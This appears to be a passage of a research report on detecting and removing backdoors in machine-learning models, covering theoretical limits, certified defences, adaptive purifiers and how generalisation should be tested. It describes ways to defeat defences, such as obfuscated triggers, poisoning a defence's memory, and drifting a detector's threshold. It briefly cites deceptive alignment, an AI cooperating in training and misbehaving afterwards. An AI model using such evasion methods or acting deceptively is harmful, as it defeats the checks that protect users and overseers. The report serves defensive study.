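4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

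The trigger here is one complete input rather than a sticker that works on many. This input is chosen at random, not by the attacker, and without this rule the defender can't win.

To see why, suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker chooses f before x* is drawn, so f almost certainly returns 0 on x*. The backdoored function must differ from f on x*, so it returns 1 there. A defender who flags any input for which the function returns 1 will almost always be right.

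If the attacker instead sees x* before choosing f, they can choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whichever pair the defender receives, it looks like a function with a single 1 in a random place and an input that almost certainly gets a 0, so the defender can only guess which pair it is.

Real attackers choose their triggers. Someone who uses a tennis ball to fool an ImageNet model, for example, has picked it because of how the model already behaves. The positive results below therefore don't cover every attacker. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for deceptive alignment, the problem that motivated them. A deceptively aligned AI system cooperates during training and stops when it notices that training is over, and the inputs on which it would misbehave aren't random.

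### What complexity and computing time do to the defender's chances

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way.

The defender wins by taking a majority vote among newly learned functions. To get each one, they label a small random sample of inputs using the suspect function and learn a new function from that sample. The sample will probably miss the few inputs on which the attacker changed the answer, so the new function should give the normal answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect function.

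A sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough to avoid the attacker's changes. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) inputs per sample, and the defender's chance of losing is then at most about

15 × VC dimension × ε

For a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, the bound is 0.15%. If ε is instead one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no strategy can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

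These conditions are hard for neural networks to meet, because their VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. A network with 11 million parameters would need an ε far below one in 11 million. The vision transformer that lost 0.2 points of accuracy must have changed its answer on at least 0.2% of clean images. At that ε, the bound is better than guessing only if the VC dimension is below about 17.

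The vote is also far too slow in general, because the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't always true. Decision trees, which compute their output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, have a defence that is much faster than learning.

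Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that a tree has 1,000 possible end points. Only one input in 2³⁰ reaches a given end point that comes after 30 questions, so at most about one random input in a million needs 30 or more questions. If f and f* disagree on x*, they also disagree on every input that follows the same paths through both trees. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, the two paths for x* must therefore contain at least 60 questions in total. The path through the normal tree almost certainly has fewer than 30, so the path through the backdoored tree must have more than 30. The defender counts the questions on an input's path and flags the input if there are 30 or more.

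This defence examines how the function reaches its answer, as TED does by following an input through a network's layers. But it is hard to extend. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from a normal one on a single input, the trigger. Each part of the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so a defender who checks the parts one at a time for rare values will find nothing, even on the trigger.

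Christiano and colleagues prove a firmer limit for ordinary programs. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic tool that rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The attacker adds one special case, "on input x*, give the opposite answer", and obfuscates the program. Even a defender who has both the code and x* can't efficiently tell that x* is special.

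The attacker in this proof changes the answer on just one input, so ε is tiny and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The program contains evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it takes too long. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, though a trained network can be very hard to interpret.

### Correcting an answer without finding the trigger

A defender doesn't need to recognise a trigger if they can work out the right answer some other way. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do this by running the model on other inputs and combining its outputs. The method works only when the true answers for different inputs have a known relationship.

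Suppose that the price of a flat in thousands of dollars is exactly 50 + 3 × its area in square metres. A model has learned this rule, but an attacker has made it value flats of about 100 square metres at 90 instead of 350. The defender doesn't know the rule's numbers. They ask the model about two random areas, say 60 and 80, instead of asking about 100 square metres, and get 230 and 290. The price rises by 60 over 20 square metres, so the line through these points reaches 350 at 100 square metres.

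One of the two answers might also be corrupted, so the defender repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median. If five pairs give 350, 350, 120, 351 and 350, the median is 350. The attacker can't corrupt most pairs without making the model inaccurate on ordinary inputs, and the defender can check its accuracy beforehand on a few labelled examples.

When inputs have many features, the defender must choose the two points so that each looks like an ordinary random input and both lie on one line through the input of interest. If either point depended predictably on that input, the attacker could corrupt the answer there too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that suitable pairs exist when ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents.

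Small errors grow when the defender extends the line. If the model had answered 231 and 289 in the example, the estimate at 100 square metres would be 347, so errors of 1 would have become an error of 3. The problem is worse in high dimensions, where random points tend to be far from the input of interest. For n features, the basic method guarantees an error of at most δ only if most of the model's answers are within δ/(20n) of the truth. With 100 features, guaranteeing an error of at most $1,000 requires most answers to be within 50 cents of the truth.

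A second version reduces this growth and removes any consistent bias in the estimates, but it assumes that errors in the true labels are harmless random noise. The method also extends to polynomial curves, but the error grows much more. For degree-3 polynomials in 100 features, the growth factor is on the order of (100 × 3²)³, or about 700 million.

The basic linear method uses the same number of queries however many features there are, and it needs labelled examples only for the accuracy check. Learning the rule from scratch would take at least roughly as many examples as there are features. This difference matters because a defender who could easily train a clean model wouldn't need the suspect one.

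The attacker's powers here are almost the reverse of those in Christiano and colleagues' game. In that game, the attacker chooses the distribution, but the trigger is chosen at random. Here, the attacker can choose any trigger but has no control over the distribution or the true rule. Both proofs work because of these limits on the attacker.

Nobody knows a rule for working out one photograph's label from the labels of a few random others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. Today the techniques suit some regression problems and simple classifiers much better than a traffic-sign reader or a chatbot.

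### Guarantees with a stated limit

Certified defences come with proofs that hold only for a limited set of attacks, such as those with triggers below a certain size or those that add at most a certain number of training examples.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse one such defence, randomised smoothing, which works at inference. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the difference between two inputs is much smaller than the noise, their noisy copies are nearly the same, so their averaged outputs must be close too. A faint trigger therefore can't change the averaged output by much, however the attacker built the model.

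The defender has to choose the noise level in advance. An attacker who knows it can use a larger trigger, or use error-correcting codes to make a signature that survives the noise. More noise defends against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that smoothing isn't an effective defence against backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen target. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof. Smoothing makes the answers to nearby inputs agree, and it keeps them accurate on average if the true labels change smoothly enough. But if the attacker has corrupted the answers to every input near one loan application, the smoothed answer to that application will be consistently wrong.

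Other certified defences control the training. A method by Levine and Feizi, which *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* discusses, combines the votes of several models. Suppose the defender splits the training set into 51 groups and trains one model on each. For a given image, 40 models vote "stop" and 11 vote "speed limit". Each poisoned example that the attacker adds falls into only one group, so 14 examples can change at most 14 votes. Even if all 14 switched from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" would still win by 26 to 25.

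Most of the attacks in this report poison far more than 14 examples. An attacker who poisons 1% of a 50,000-image dataset adds about 500. Even if all the models agreed, the defender would need at least 1,001 of them, with about 50 training images each. Models trained on so few images miss rare but useful features, which is why *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* finds that such methods can certify only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy.

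*RAB* (2020) trains many models on copies of the training data with different random noise, and its certificate covers only attacker changes up to a limited size. In tests on triggered inputs that fooled an ordinary model, it was right about 40% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and just over 30% of the time on ImageNette. The share of inputs for which *RAB* can prove its answer safe can't be higher than these measured rates.

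TextGuard certifies text classifiers against triggers with a limited number of words. It divides words into groups, trains a classifier on each group's words and takes a vote. A three-word trigger can affect at most three groups, so if eight of nine classifiers would label a review negative without the trigger, "negative" still wins by at least five votes to four. The guarantee doesn't cover a style trigger that changes words in most of the groups.

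All three of these training-based defences are useless to someone who downloads a finished model.

### What this leaves for practical networks

The theorems rule out a detector that always works against an attacker who can build the model in any way and choose any trigger. They don't show that an inference-time defence must fail when outside circumstances limit the attacker to a particular family of triggers, such as stickers on road signs.

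How the attacker gets access therefore matters a lot. The signature attack and the obfuscated program both require someone who can write the model's computation directly. An attacker who can only add images to a public dataset has much less control. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think such poisoning would probably leave traces that existing methods can detect, but they have not proved this. Qi and colleagues have shown that careful poisoning can remove much of the separation that many detectors rely on.

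Defenders can also get information that the theorems assume they lack. In the obfuscation proof, anyone with the secret key that the attacker used to build the program could easily recognise the trigger. Records of how a network was trained might help in a similar way. A customer could also demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran an agreed training algorithm. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof would cost considerably more than the training itself, and it would be better suited to a provider that only supplies computing power than to one that also designs the model.

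A defender who has only the finished model can still get outside information from a second model, as CleanGen does for text, provided the same attacker hasn't compromised both.

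## What makes a defence adaptive, and which designs have been tried?

If no defence can handle every possible trigger, a defender may prefer one that changes as triggers change. Ma and colleagues call for adaptive strategies in *Safety at Scale*, but they don't specify one, and "adaptive" can mean at least four things:

- The defence chooses its settings separately for each input, for example by adding more noise to the suspicious parts of a photograph.
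- The defence remembers earlier inputs and uses that memory on later ones.
- The defender trains the defence on many different attacks, hoping it will recognise a new one.
- Researchers redesign the defence after an attack weakens it, as they did when they turned TED into TED-LaST.

A defence that adjusts to each input still follows a fixed rule, so it handles a new kind of trigger only if that rule works on it. A memory of past triggers can't help with the first trigger of a new kind. Training on many attacks helps only if the new attack resembles the old ones. Researchers can redesign a defence around a new idea, but users have no protection until they find one, and the next attacker can study the new version too.

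### Adjusting to each input

ZIP blurs every part of an image equally, although a faint warp and a bright sticker need very different amounts of damage. Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox* (2024), vary the damage from pixel to pixel. They first applied ten attacks to CIFAR-10 images and measured how visible each trigger was and how much random noise stopped it. Faint triggers stopped working after a little noise, and the triggers that survived heavier noise were all fairly visible. SampDetox uses this pattern as follows:

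1. Add a little noise to the whole image, using 20 steps of a diffusion model's noising process, and let the diffusion model remove it. This should destroy faint triggers.
2. Compare the restored image with the original and give each pixel i a score M_i, which is higher where the two differ more.
3. Add 120 × M_i steps of noise to pixel i of the restored image, and let the diffusion model remove that too.

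A pixel with a score of 0.05 gets six steps of noise, and one with a score of 0.8 gets 96. On a stop sign with a bright sticker, the diffusion model should redraw the red background almost exactly but not the sticker, so the sticker gets most of the extra noise.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, SampDetox cut the average success rate of the ten attacks from 97.9% to 3.6%, while average clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.6%. The second round of noise, which is applied pixel by pixel, mattered only for visible triggers. SIG, which covers the image with a wave pattern, still had a success rate of 92.3% after the first round and 11.0% after the second. For the five faint triggers, the second round changed the success rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

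SampDetox relies on a diffusion model that can redraw ordinary content but not the trigger. When Yang and colleagues protected a face-recognition model with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, clean accuracy in the BadNets test fell from 94.4% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on faces brought it back to 88.6%. SampDetox is also less effective when the diffusion model can redraw the trigger. The CBA attack (not the text attack of the same name described earlier) joins two natural images and uses the combination as its trigger, and SampDetox cut its success rate only from 90.2% to 37.3%.

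*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) found a much simpler failure in an independent test of SampDetox on CIFAR-10. A BadNets attack with a 6×6-pixel patch still succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% in SampDetox's original BadNets test. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion model redraws a patch of this size. If so, both rounds fail together, because the restored patch looks like the original and so gets little extra noise. Across the ten attacks they tested, SampDetox left an average attack success rate of 29.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 77.9%. Miah and Bi were promoting a competing method, but their explanation is consistent with how SampDetox works.

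The Lite-BD defence adjusts to each input by trying a second treatment when the first leaves the model's label unchanged. It first shrinks the image and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If the label changes, Lite-BD returns the new one. Otherwise, it splits the image into frequency bands, from broad shading to fine texture, and removes one band at a time. If removing a band changes the label, Lite-BD uses that version of the image. If several bands have this effect, it chooses the band with the finest detail. If none does, it treats the image as clean.

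The second treatment helps with triggers that survive resizing. The LF attack, whose trigger is a smooth pattern spread over the whole image, still succeeded 94.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 after resizing alone, but only 11.1% of the time after both treatments. With the better version of Lite-BD, the average success rate across all ten attacks was 7.2%. It took about 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 6.2 seconds for SampDetox in the same tests.

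A changed label is an unreliable sign that a trigger has been removed. If resizing makes the model misclassify a clean image, Lite-BD returns the wrong label, and each band it then removes can cause the same error. The same version lowered average clean accuracy from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and from 93.3% to 82.6% on GTSRB.

Miah and Bi chose resizing as Lite-BD's main operation after comparing ten transformations on five attacks. They then evaluated the finished defence on those five attacks and five others, so their results also allow a rough test on attacks that played no part in the choice. The averages below are calculated from their results.

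| Dataset | ASR on the five attacks used to choose resizing | ASR on the five other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| GTSRB | 20.2% | 19.7% |

Lite-BD did about as well on the other five attacks, so the choice of resizing doesn't seem to have been overfitted. The comparison doesn't show the same for the second treatment, frequency filtering. It suits LF, one of those five attacks, so well that Miah and Bi may have added it with LF in mind.

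### Remembering earlier inputs

TRIM, the defence in *Beyond Small Patches*, keeps a memory of image regions it has already examined. For each new image, it works as follows:

1. Cut the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model, and set aside any region larger than a quarter of the image, which is probably the main object or the background.
2. Turn each remaining region into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a separate image network.
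3. Compare the embedding with two memories, one of benign regions and one of triggers. If it is close enough to a stored region, reuse the earlier verdict.
4. Otherwise, paint over the region with plausible content and query the protected model. Store the region as a trigger if the label changes and as benign if it doesn't.
5. Paint over all the regions judged to be triggers and classify the result.

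The similarity between embeddings z_i and z_j is

κ = exp(−γ × ‖z_i − z_j‖²)

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. TRIM reuses a verdict when κ exceeds 0.9. If γ were 1, that would require a squared distance below about 0.105.

On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the success rate of a single BadNets trigger from 97.17% to 3.30%. For input-aware triggers, the rate fell from 98.12% to only 16.34%. According to *Beyond Small Patches*, the drop was smaller because triggers made for a particular image seldom match anything in memory and are harder to isolate as a separate region.

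The difficulty of isolating these triggers probably matters more. When a region matches nothing in memory, TRIM tests it from scratch, so a failed match takes longer but doesn't let the trigger through. TRIM's result against VSSC supports this. VSSC's triggers also differ between images, but they are objects that belong in the scene, which a segmentation model can outline. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, TRIM cut the attack's success rate from 91.6% to 5.1%.

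The memory therefore mainly saves work. After 1,000 images, TRIM had to paint over only 10% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the ImageNet subset. The memory may also help when an image contains two triggers and one is stronger. Painting over the weaker trigger leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM misses it. Once the stronger trigger is in memory, TRIM can concentrate on the remaining regions of later images.

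The main comparison used 3×3-pixel triggers, apparently even for the Blended attack, so Blended's low success rate (6.1% on CIFAR-10) probably doesn't show that TRIM can handle an overlay covering the whole image. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.6% to 76.8% on the ImageNet subset.

TRIM's running time is unclear. Repainting took about seven seconds per image on the ImageNet subset, where each image had about 52 candidate regions. But in a separate timing, a single repainting with a diffusion model took 5.9 seconds, which would be about five minutes for 52 regions. A simpler repainting method took 0.02 seconds.

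### Corrupting the memory

A defence that learns while in use can also learn to treat a trigger as benign. Suppose an attacker sends TRIM a photograph of a stop sign with two copies of the trigger sticker. When TRIM paints over either copy, the other still makes the model classify the sign as "speed limit". Because the label doesn't change, TRIM stores the sticker as benign. When someone later puts one sticker on a real stop sign, TRIM matches it to the stored sticker and doesn't paint over it.

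This attack follows from TRIM's published procedure, but the main experiments don't test it. It may not be easy to carry out, since TRIM cut the success rate to 3.5% on images with two triggers in those experiments. *Beyond Small Patches* presents that result as evidence for the configuration tested and doesn't guarantee that it holds for triggers that interact.

Memory can also preserve false positives. The number on a speed-limit sign covers a small part of the photograph, and painting over it is likely to change the predicted label. TRIM would then store the number as a trigger and might remove it from every similar sign.

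As a precaution, TRIM could recheck some remembered verdicts. If it retested one in ten of its matches on CIFAR-10, it would repaint about 19% of regions instead of 10%. An attacker whose sticker had been wrongly judged benign could then expect about nine successes before the first recheck. Rechecking would limit the damage, but nine successes may still be too many if each is a misread stop sign.

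A detector that updates its threshold faces a similar risk. Suppose it flags inputs that score more than 2 above a running average of accepted inputs. Clean scores have a mean of 0, triggered scores have a mean of 3, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The detector starts with a threshold of 2 and catches 84% of triggered inputs. An attacker then sends a stream of inputs without triggers that score just below the threshold. If these make up a third of the traffic, the average μ settles where

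μ = (1/3) × (μ + 2) + (2/3) × 0

so μ = 1. The threshold has risen to 3, and the detector now catches only 50% of triggered inputs. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic would move the average by only about 0.1, so this attack is much more practical against a small service, or one that keeps a separate threshold for each customer.

FIRE could also be vulnerable because it updates its estimate with each flagged image, so an attacker could choose images that push the estimate in a harmful direction.

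### Learning from many attacks

MNTD is designed to handle new attacks by training on a wide variety of backdoors. It trains many models, some clean and some with randomly generated backdoors, and then trains a second classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. This is called a meta-classifier because each example it classifies is a whole model. A customer can use it to decide whether to reject a model, but not to identify which incoming images contain a trigger.

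*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates another model-inspection method on a similar pool of 288 object-detection models, covering two architectures, two datasets and three attacks. For each attack, the researchers drew the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate at random, and discarded backdoored models in which the attack had failed. The method's average accuracy was 97%, but this is a best case because they set the threshold to maximise accuracy on the same pool.

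A defender could use such a pool to train an input-level detector. They would run clean and triggered images through every backdoored model and record how the predicted labels change when the images are brightened, blended or damaged in various ways. A classifier trained on these records could learn which combinations of changes indicate a trigger, instead of relying on a single pattern chosen by a researcher.

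Varying a trigger's size and position doesn't necessarily prepare a detector for other kinds of trigger. A detector trained on 1,000 different patches, for example, may learn nothing about warps. To find out, a researcher has to leave whole trigger families out of the training pool and test the detector on them. The detector must also work on models outside the pool, and triggers don't produce the same responses in every architecture. Training the pool also takes time. At ten minutes per model, 1,000 small models would take about a week on one graphics card.

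### Learning only what is normal

A defender can avoid collecting attacks by learning how clean inputs behave and flagging anything unusual. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for speech models, such as those that recognise a speaker's voice. It needs only the model's predicted labels and a set of clean recordings.

It combines two observations about triggers. Some are so strong that they still determine the label after the defender mixes in another person's speech, while others are so fragile that they stop working after a change that a speech model should tolerate, such as a slight echo. STRIP tests only for the first behaviour.

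For each recording x, STEP makes two sets of measurements:

- It mixes x with a random clean recording r, as αx + (1 − α)r. It does this five times at each of three values of α and records how often the label changes at each value.
- It applies 11 mild distortions, including noise, echo, filtering and changes of speed, and records whether each one changes the label.

The first set gives three numbers and the second gives 11 yes-or-no answers, at a cost of 26 extra queries. STEP trains a separate outlier detector for each set, using only clean recordings, and then adds the two suspicion scores. The score that varies less on clean recordings gets more weight. If σ_B² and σ_P² are the variances of the mixing and distortion scores, the weight on the mixing score is

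β = (1/σ_B²) / (1/σ_B² + 1/σ_P²)

With variances of 0.01 and 0.04, for example, the mixing score gets a weight of 0.8 and the distortion score 0.2.

The main tests of STEP used seven attacks on a model that identifies 251 speakers. The triggers included a fixed tone, an inaudible high-pitched sound, a change of emotional tone and the echo of a particular room. STEP's average AUROC was 0.979. Its average equal error rate was 4.5%, so with a suitable threshold it misses about 4.5% of triggered recordings and flags about the same share of clean ones.

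STRIP averaged 0.904 and SCALE-UP 0.500. SCALE-UP failed because the speech models first adjusted every recording to a standard volume, which cancelled the volume change the defence relies on. On a system that skipped this adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98. TeCo averaged 0.228, far below chance, because its distortions usually disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers.

Wang and colleagues then changed the model and the task but kept STEP's distortions and settings the same. They retrained only the outlier detectors, using clean recordings for each new model.

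| Network | Task | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector (main tests) | Identifying speakers | 0.979 | 4.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Identifying speakers | 0.983 | 3.6% |
| x-vector | Recognising spoken commands | 0.975 | 4.4% |
| Convolutional | Recognising spoken commands | 0.926 | 10.6% |
| Recurrent | Recognising spoken commands | 0.915 | 11.7% |

STEP also scored 0.998 on a system that decides whether a voice belongs to an enrolled speaker, although that test used only one attack, a simple tone. In another test, the researchers played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every recording on which the attack still worked, but judging the detector also requires its false alarm rate on clean recordings made in the same room.

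These are strong results for transfer because STEP saw none of the seven attacks during training, but the researchers knew about some of them when they designed it. They cite the room-echo attack as evidence that triggers can be fragile, and echo is one of the 11 distortions. STEP's AUROC of 0.957 against that attack is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than a result on an unfamiliar trigger would be. All seven attacks also poisoned 20% of the training data, and lighter poisoning might produce triggers that behave more like ordinary speech.

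The experiments also do not include an attacker who trains a backdoor to evade STEP. Wang and colleagues argue that evasion would be difficult, because a trigger that survives distortion tends to dominate when mixed with other speech. But ordinary speech can survive distortion without dominating a mixture. A familiar voice is recognisable through mild noise but hard to recognise under a louder voice. An attacker would need a trigger that behaves in the same way.

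### Planting a second backdoor

PDB relies on a trigger the defender chooses, so the defender doesn't have to adapt to the attacker's trigger. During training, the defender adds this trigger to some images and changes their labels according to a secret, reversible rule. When the model is in use, the defender adds the same trigger to every incoming image and reverses the rule on the predicted label to get the answer.

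Suppose the traffic-sign labels are numbered and the rule is to add 1. "Stop" is number 7, so the model learns to answer 8 when it sees a stop sign with the defender's trigger. When the model is in use, the defender adds the trigger to a photograph of a stop sign, gets the answer 8, and subtracts 1 to recover "stop". If the photograph also contains the attacker's sticker, PDB still works as long as the defender's trigger determines the model's answer, whatever the attacker's trigger looks like.

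If the attacker's trigger determines the model's output, the defender still subtracts 1 from the label. An attacker aiming for label 20 ("speed limit") therefore gets label 19. This counts as a failed attack under the usual attack success rate (ASR), but the sign is still misread. An attacker who knew the rule could aim for label 21 and get 20.

PDB adds almost nothing to the running time, but the defender must control training, so it can't help someone who downloads or rents a finished model. PDB also has to be strong enough to overcome an unknown backdoor without damaging the model's ordinary abilities, which may partly explain its loss of clean accuracy in Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100.

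### Combining detectors

STEP combines two detectors, and its tests show how much each contributed. The table gives AUROC on the speaker-identification model.

| Attack | Mixing only | Distortions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.998 | 0.895 | 0.9997 |
| Emotional tone | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| Room echo | 0.581 | 0.940 | 0.957 |

Mixing alone was little better than guessing on two of these attacks, but adding it to the distortion score improved the result on both. This is good evidence that detectors based on different behaviours can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

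It matters how the defender combines them. Suppose a service has three detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, and their errors are independent. If the service rejects an input whenever any detector flags it, the share of clean inputs rejected is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

With ten such detectors, the share would be about 40%. Real detectors' errors usually overlap, which lowers the share. If all three always flagged the same clean inputs, it would stay at 5%.

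The service could instead require two of the three to agree. That almost eliminates false alarms but also gives up much of the extra coverage. Suppose each detector catches 95% of the triggers it suits and flags other triggers at the same 5% rate as clean inputs:

| Rule | Clean inputs rejected | Trigger that suits all three | Trigger that suits only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one detector flags the input | 14.3% | 99.99% caught | 95.5% caught |
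| At least two flag it | 0.7% | 99.3% caught | 9.3% caught |

Voting works well against triggers that several detectors already catch, which are the ones a defender needs the least help with. Adding the scores, as STEP does, is a compromise, because one very high score can flag an input even when the other is ordinary.

### Comparing the designs

The table below covers the designs that act on individual inputs. Clean accuracy is an average on CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise.

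| Design | Triggers it should cover | Access it needs | Time | Clean accuracy | Risk of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SampDetox | Faint ones, and visible ones a diffusion model won't redraw | The input, plus a diffusion model suited to the data | 0.07 to 0.5 s per image; 6.2 s in the re-test | 90.9% to 88.6%; 93.3% to 77.9% in the re-test | No memory to corrupt |
| Lite-BD | Those that resizing or removing one frequency band destroys | Predicted labels, plus a super-resolution network | 0.05 s per image | 93.3% to 88.2% | No memory to corrupt |
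| TRIM | Those that form a separate region | Predicted labels, plus segmentation and repainting models | About 7 s of repainting per image on the ImageNet subset | 91.9% to 85.8% | An attacker may get a trigger stored as benign |
| STEP | Those that make the label unusually stable or fragile | Predicted labels and clean recordings | 26 extra queries, which can run as a batch | Answers unchanged, but about 4.5% of clean recordings flagged at the equal error rate | An attacker may tamper with the clean recordings |
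| PDB | Any that the defender's own trigger overrides | Control of training | Almost none | About 75% to between 61% and 65% on CIFAR-100, in Abad and colleagues' tests | An attacker may learn the secret rule |

A customer who rents a model could use any of these except PDB. Lite-BD and the faster version of SampDetox are the most practical purifiers for a customer who needs quick answers, but SampDetox is hard to rely on, given its re-test results, without testing it on the customer's own data. STEP has the best evidence of transfer between models, although only for speech. A version for photographs would need its own set of mild distortions, and TeCo's results on audio show that distortions chosen for one kind of data can rank inputs backwards on another.

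## How should a claim that a defence generalises be tested?

STEP's software had no prior exposure to the attacks used in its tests, but its designers knew about some of them. A stricter test would use attacks new to both the software and its designers, and would set the criteria for success in advance.

### Fix the threat model and the settings

The tester first states what the attacker can change and what the defender can see. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) does this clearly. Its defender uses a third-party model, sees only the model's final decisions and knows nothing about the attack. The statement should also name the trigger families that the defence claims to cover, because failure against a warping trigger doesn't refute a claim about patch triggers.

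The designers then freeze the defence, including its threshold or the rule for setting it. A rule such as "flag anything that scores above 99% of 1,000 clean images from the new setting" lets a defender recalibrate without learning anything about the attack. By running the defence with both the old threshold and the recalibrated one, the tester can tell whether a failure comes from a misplaced threshold or from a score that doesn't work.

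Competing defences should be treated equally. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defence or putting the same effort into tuning each one. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents a scanner that checks whole models for backdoors, and tunes the thresholds of competing methods on models that it doesn't use to test them.

### Withhold whole trigger families

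Suppose a designer develops a masking defence against a white square trigger in the corner of each image, then tests it on a red star in the centre. The colour, shape and position are new, but the defence relies only on the trigger being confined to one small region, and the star still is. Success would show that the designer hadn't fitted the defence to white squares, but it wouldn't show whether the defence works against overlays or warps.

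Withholding every patch attack during tuning is a harder test. The designer tunes the defence on overlays, warps and other families, none of which is confined to a small region, and then checks whether it stops patches. With six families, the tester can repeat this six times, withholding a different family each time.

The attack families should be defined by more than how their triggers look. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that are hard to detect in different places, such as the pixels, the internal representation and the weights. They describe one attack, Grond, as stealthy in all three. To test a detector that uses activations, the tester could withhold every attack whose triggered inputs produce activations similar to those of clean inputs, whatever the triggers look like.

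Rotating the families protects against tuning, but a designer who knows all six can still choose a defence idea that suits those six. The best protection is for someone else to keep the test attacks secret. The US government's TrojAI programme did this for detectors that scan whole models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, each round had a public training set of models, a hidden test set and a further holdout set. Teams could submit a detector to the hidden test roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually have fitted their detectors to it. The holdout set let the evaluators check for this.

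In the image-classification round of February 2021, results were often better on the training models than on the hidden ones. Results on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so the teams don't seem to have exploited the repeated submissions.

Running the detectors on models from other rounds was a harder test. One team's entries for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team improved with experience, and some of its February entries also did well on the August models. Testing on a different round is closer to testing against a new family of attacks, whereas using a holdout set from the same round is like testing against another patch.

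### What a small number of families can establish

Suppose a defence stops all five withheld families, where "stops" means reducing the attack success rate below a limit fixed in advance. If the defence could stop a share p of all possible families, and the tester had drawn these five at random, the chance of five successes would be p⁵. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

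p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

A perfect result on five families is therefore compatible with a defence that would fail on 45% of the rest. If the defence stopped only four of the five, the bound would fall to about 34%. To raise the bound to 90%, the defence would have to be tested on 29 families and stop them all. Testing 10,000 images from each family gives a precise result for that family but doesn't raise the bound, because the number of families is still five.

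Even this bound is optimistic, because attack families are not sampled at random. Researchers test attacks with public code, whereas attackers look for one that works. Researchers should therefore report the worst result for each family and setting alongside the average.

### Vary the dataset, architecture and poisoning rate

*DeBackdoor* (2025), another study of model scanning, covers eight types of attack. In one set of 2,000 models, however, the architecture changes with the dataset: MNIST is paired with a small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, and GTSRB with a vision transformer. If a detector failed on the GTSRB models, nobody could tell whether the road-sign images or the transformer caused the failure.

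The tester should therefore start from one base setting and change the dataset, the architecture and the poisoning rate one at a time, then in combination, because the effect of one can depend on the others. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the vision transformer was the hardest network for many defences to protect on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it gave the most usable results when combined with Meta-Sift. Varying only the network on CIFAR-100 would have led to the wrong conclusion about ImageNet-1K. The tester should also measure the attack's success rate without a defence for each combination, as a comparison.

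Some combinations are impossible because a clean-label attack can poison only images that already belong to the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. For these attacks, the tester can instead vary the share of the target class that the attacker poisons.

The test should also include weak backdoors. Researchers usually discard models in which the attack failed. This is reasonable, but a strict filter leaves only strong backdoors. For example, Wang and colleagues kept a backdoored object detector only if the trigger pushed its mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, below 0.05.

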